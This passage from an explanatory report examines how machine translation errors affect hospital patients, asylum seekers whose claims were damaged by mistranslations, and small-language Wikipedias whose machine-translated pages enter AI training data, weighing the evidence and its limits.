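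The rule is harder to follow in a language with few qualified translators. In an emergency, it lets an untrained adult interpret speech until a qualified interpreter arrives, but it has no matching exception for written machine translation. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary of official guidance by the law firm McDermott, describes the review as due "as soon as practicable". This suggests that a hospital might hand over an urgent translation and have someone check it afterwards. The firm also thinks officials are less concerned about text that doesn't affect anyone's rights. Brewster and colleagues likewise suggest, in their 2025 study, that appointment scheduling might not need a human if the system has met strict standards in the language concerned.

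### Asylum claims

The health rule doesn't apply to asylum officers or immigration courts, where a small translation error can also have serious consequences. Officials compare an applicant's written statement and interviews, and may treat a discrepancy as a sign of lying.

In the best-known case, a US court denied the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written application didn't match her interviews, according to a report by the news site Rest of World quoted in Boing Boing's *AI translation puts asylum seekers in jeopardy* (2023). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, attributes the mismatch to a translation tool that allegedly changed "I" to "we". A wrong pronoun would barely affect an average quality score, but here it may have changed the account of who was present at an event.

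Respond Crisis Translation, a group of translators who help migrants, gives another example in *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*. A woman's account of abuse by *mi jefe* was mistranslated. The phrase literally means "my boss" but is also a common way to refer to one's father. Spanish has plenty of digital text, so this kind of mistake isn't confined to low-resource languages. The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) reports names translated as months of the year and incorrect time frames. PBS's *Lost in Translation* reports that tools had trouble with military ranks in Pashto and Dari, which matters to Afghans whose claims depend on having worked with US forces.

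ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* describes an internal manual that told immigration officers to run refugees' social media posts through free online translators. An applicant may never learn that an officer misread a post, which makes the error harder to challenge than a bad translation of a statement.

These reports show that such errors happen and how they can damage a claim, but not how often they happen. Even the details of the Pashto case are uncertain. The database records a single source, dates the incident to 2020 and names a government agency where Rest of World names a court. In 2023, Respond Crisis Translation wrote in *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* that errors had led to the rejection of at least one Afghan claim "in the past year", which could be a second case or the same one with a different date. *Faulty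 translations jeopardize asylum applications*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, gives another explanation of how "we" can damage a claim, which is that officials think several people have filed one application.

A translator with the group said that 40% of Afghan cases were affected, according to Taipei Times (2023). That figure is likely to be higher than the share among all applicants, because the group tends to see people whose cases have already gone wrong. Its translators also have a professional interest in the question. But many errors probably go unnoticed because nobody rereads the original. Estimating the true rate would require qualified Pashto and Dari readers to compare the originals with the English in a random sample of applications. Even then, finding an error in a rejected application wouldn't prove that it caused the rejection.

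### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Translation errors on a public website can mislead many readers and enter the training data of later models. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and for some small languages it makes up much of the online text.

Volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025). The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

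When Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost everything in it. Wikimedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition. The committee explained in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation tools had often produced nonsense.

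A model trained on machine-translated Greenlandic Wikipedia pages learns the earlier system's mistakes as normal Greenlandic, and people then use the new model to write more pages. A few thousand bad articles would be a negligible share of the training data in English, but they could be a large share in Greenlandic. Machine-translated text can still be useful for training. Song and colleagues used it successfully for Luxembourgish, but their machine translations were in English, and the Luxembourgish had come from people. In the Wikipedia pages, the errors are in Greenlandic, the language for which the model most needs good training data.

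The reporting is good evidence that the pages exist, but the African figures are volunteers' estimates, and an Inuktitut page with some machine-translated passages may still be mostly correct. Nobody has measured how much these pages have harmed a particular model. Developers can filter out suspect text, but doing this well in Greenlandic requires a program or person able to tell good Greenlandic from bad.

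### When the alternative is no translation

Most of the hospital studies compare machine translation with professional translation, which many patients never receive. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation commonly takes several days, by which time the family has gone home. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021) notes that most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone but often have no way to order an urgent written translation, which leads many staff to use machine translation.

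An imperfect translation can be much better than nothing in these circumstances. If the clinic's address and the next appointment date are correct, the patient has useful information that the English page didn't provide. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting in health care, reports that patients often find even imperfect help reassuring, while clinicians worry more about errors.

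A poor translation can be more dangerous than none. A patient with an English leaflet they can't read knows they need help and may phone the hospital or ask a relative, but one with a fluent Somali leaflet that leaves out the rescue medicine has no reason to ask, especially if they have been reassured. The clinical studies compared machine translations with professional ones or with each other, not with the English text alone, so they can't show how often a poor translation helps more than it harms.

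The direction of translation also matters, because models generally translate into English better than out of it. A doctor using a machine to read a patient's Somali note can also ask about anything that seems odd, but a patient reading machine-translated Somali at home does not have that check. Printing the English beside the translation would at least let a relative, pharmacist or interpreter compare the two.

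*A Pragmatic Assessment* recommends writing urgent instructions in English and having a certified interpreter explain them aloud. This avoids a written translation, but the patient goes home with a page they can't read and has to remember the dose.
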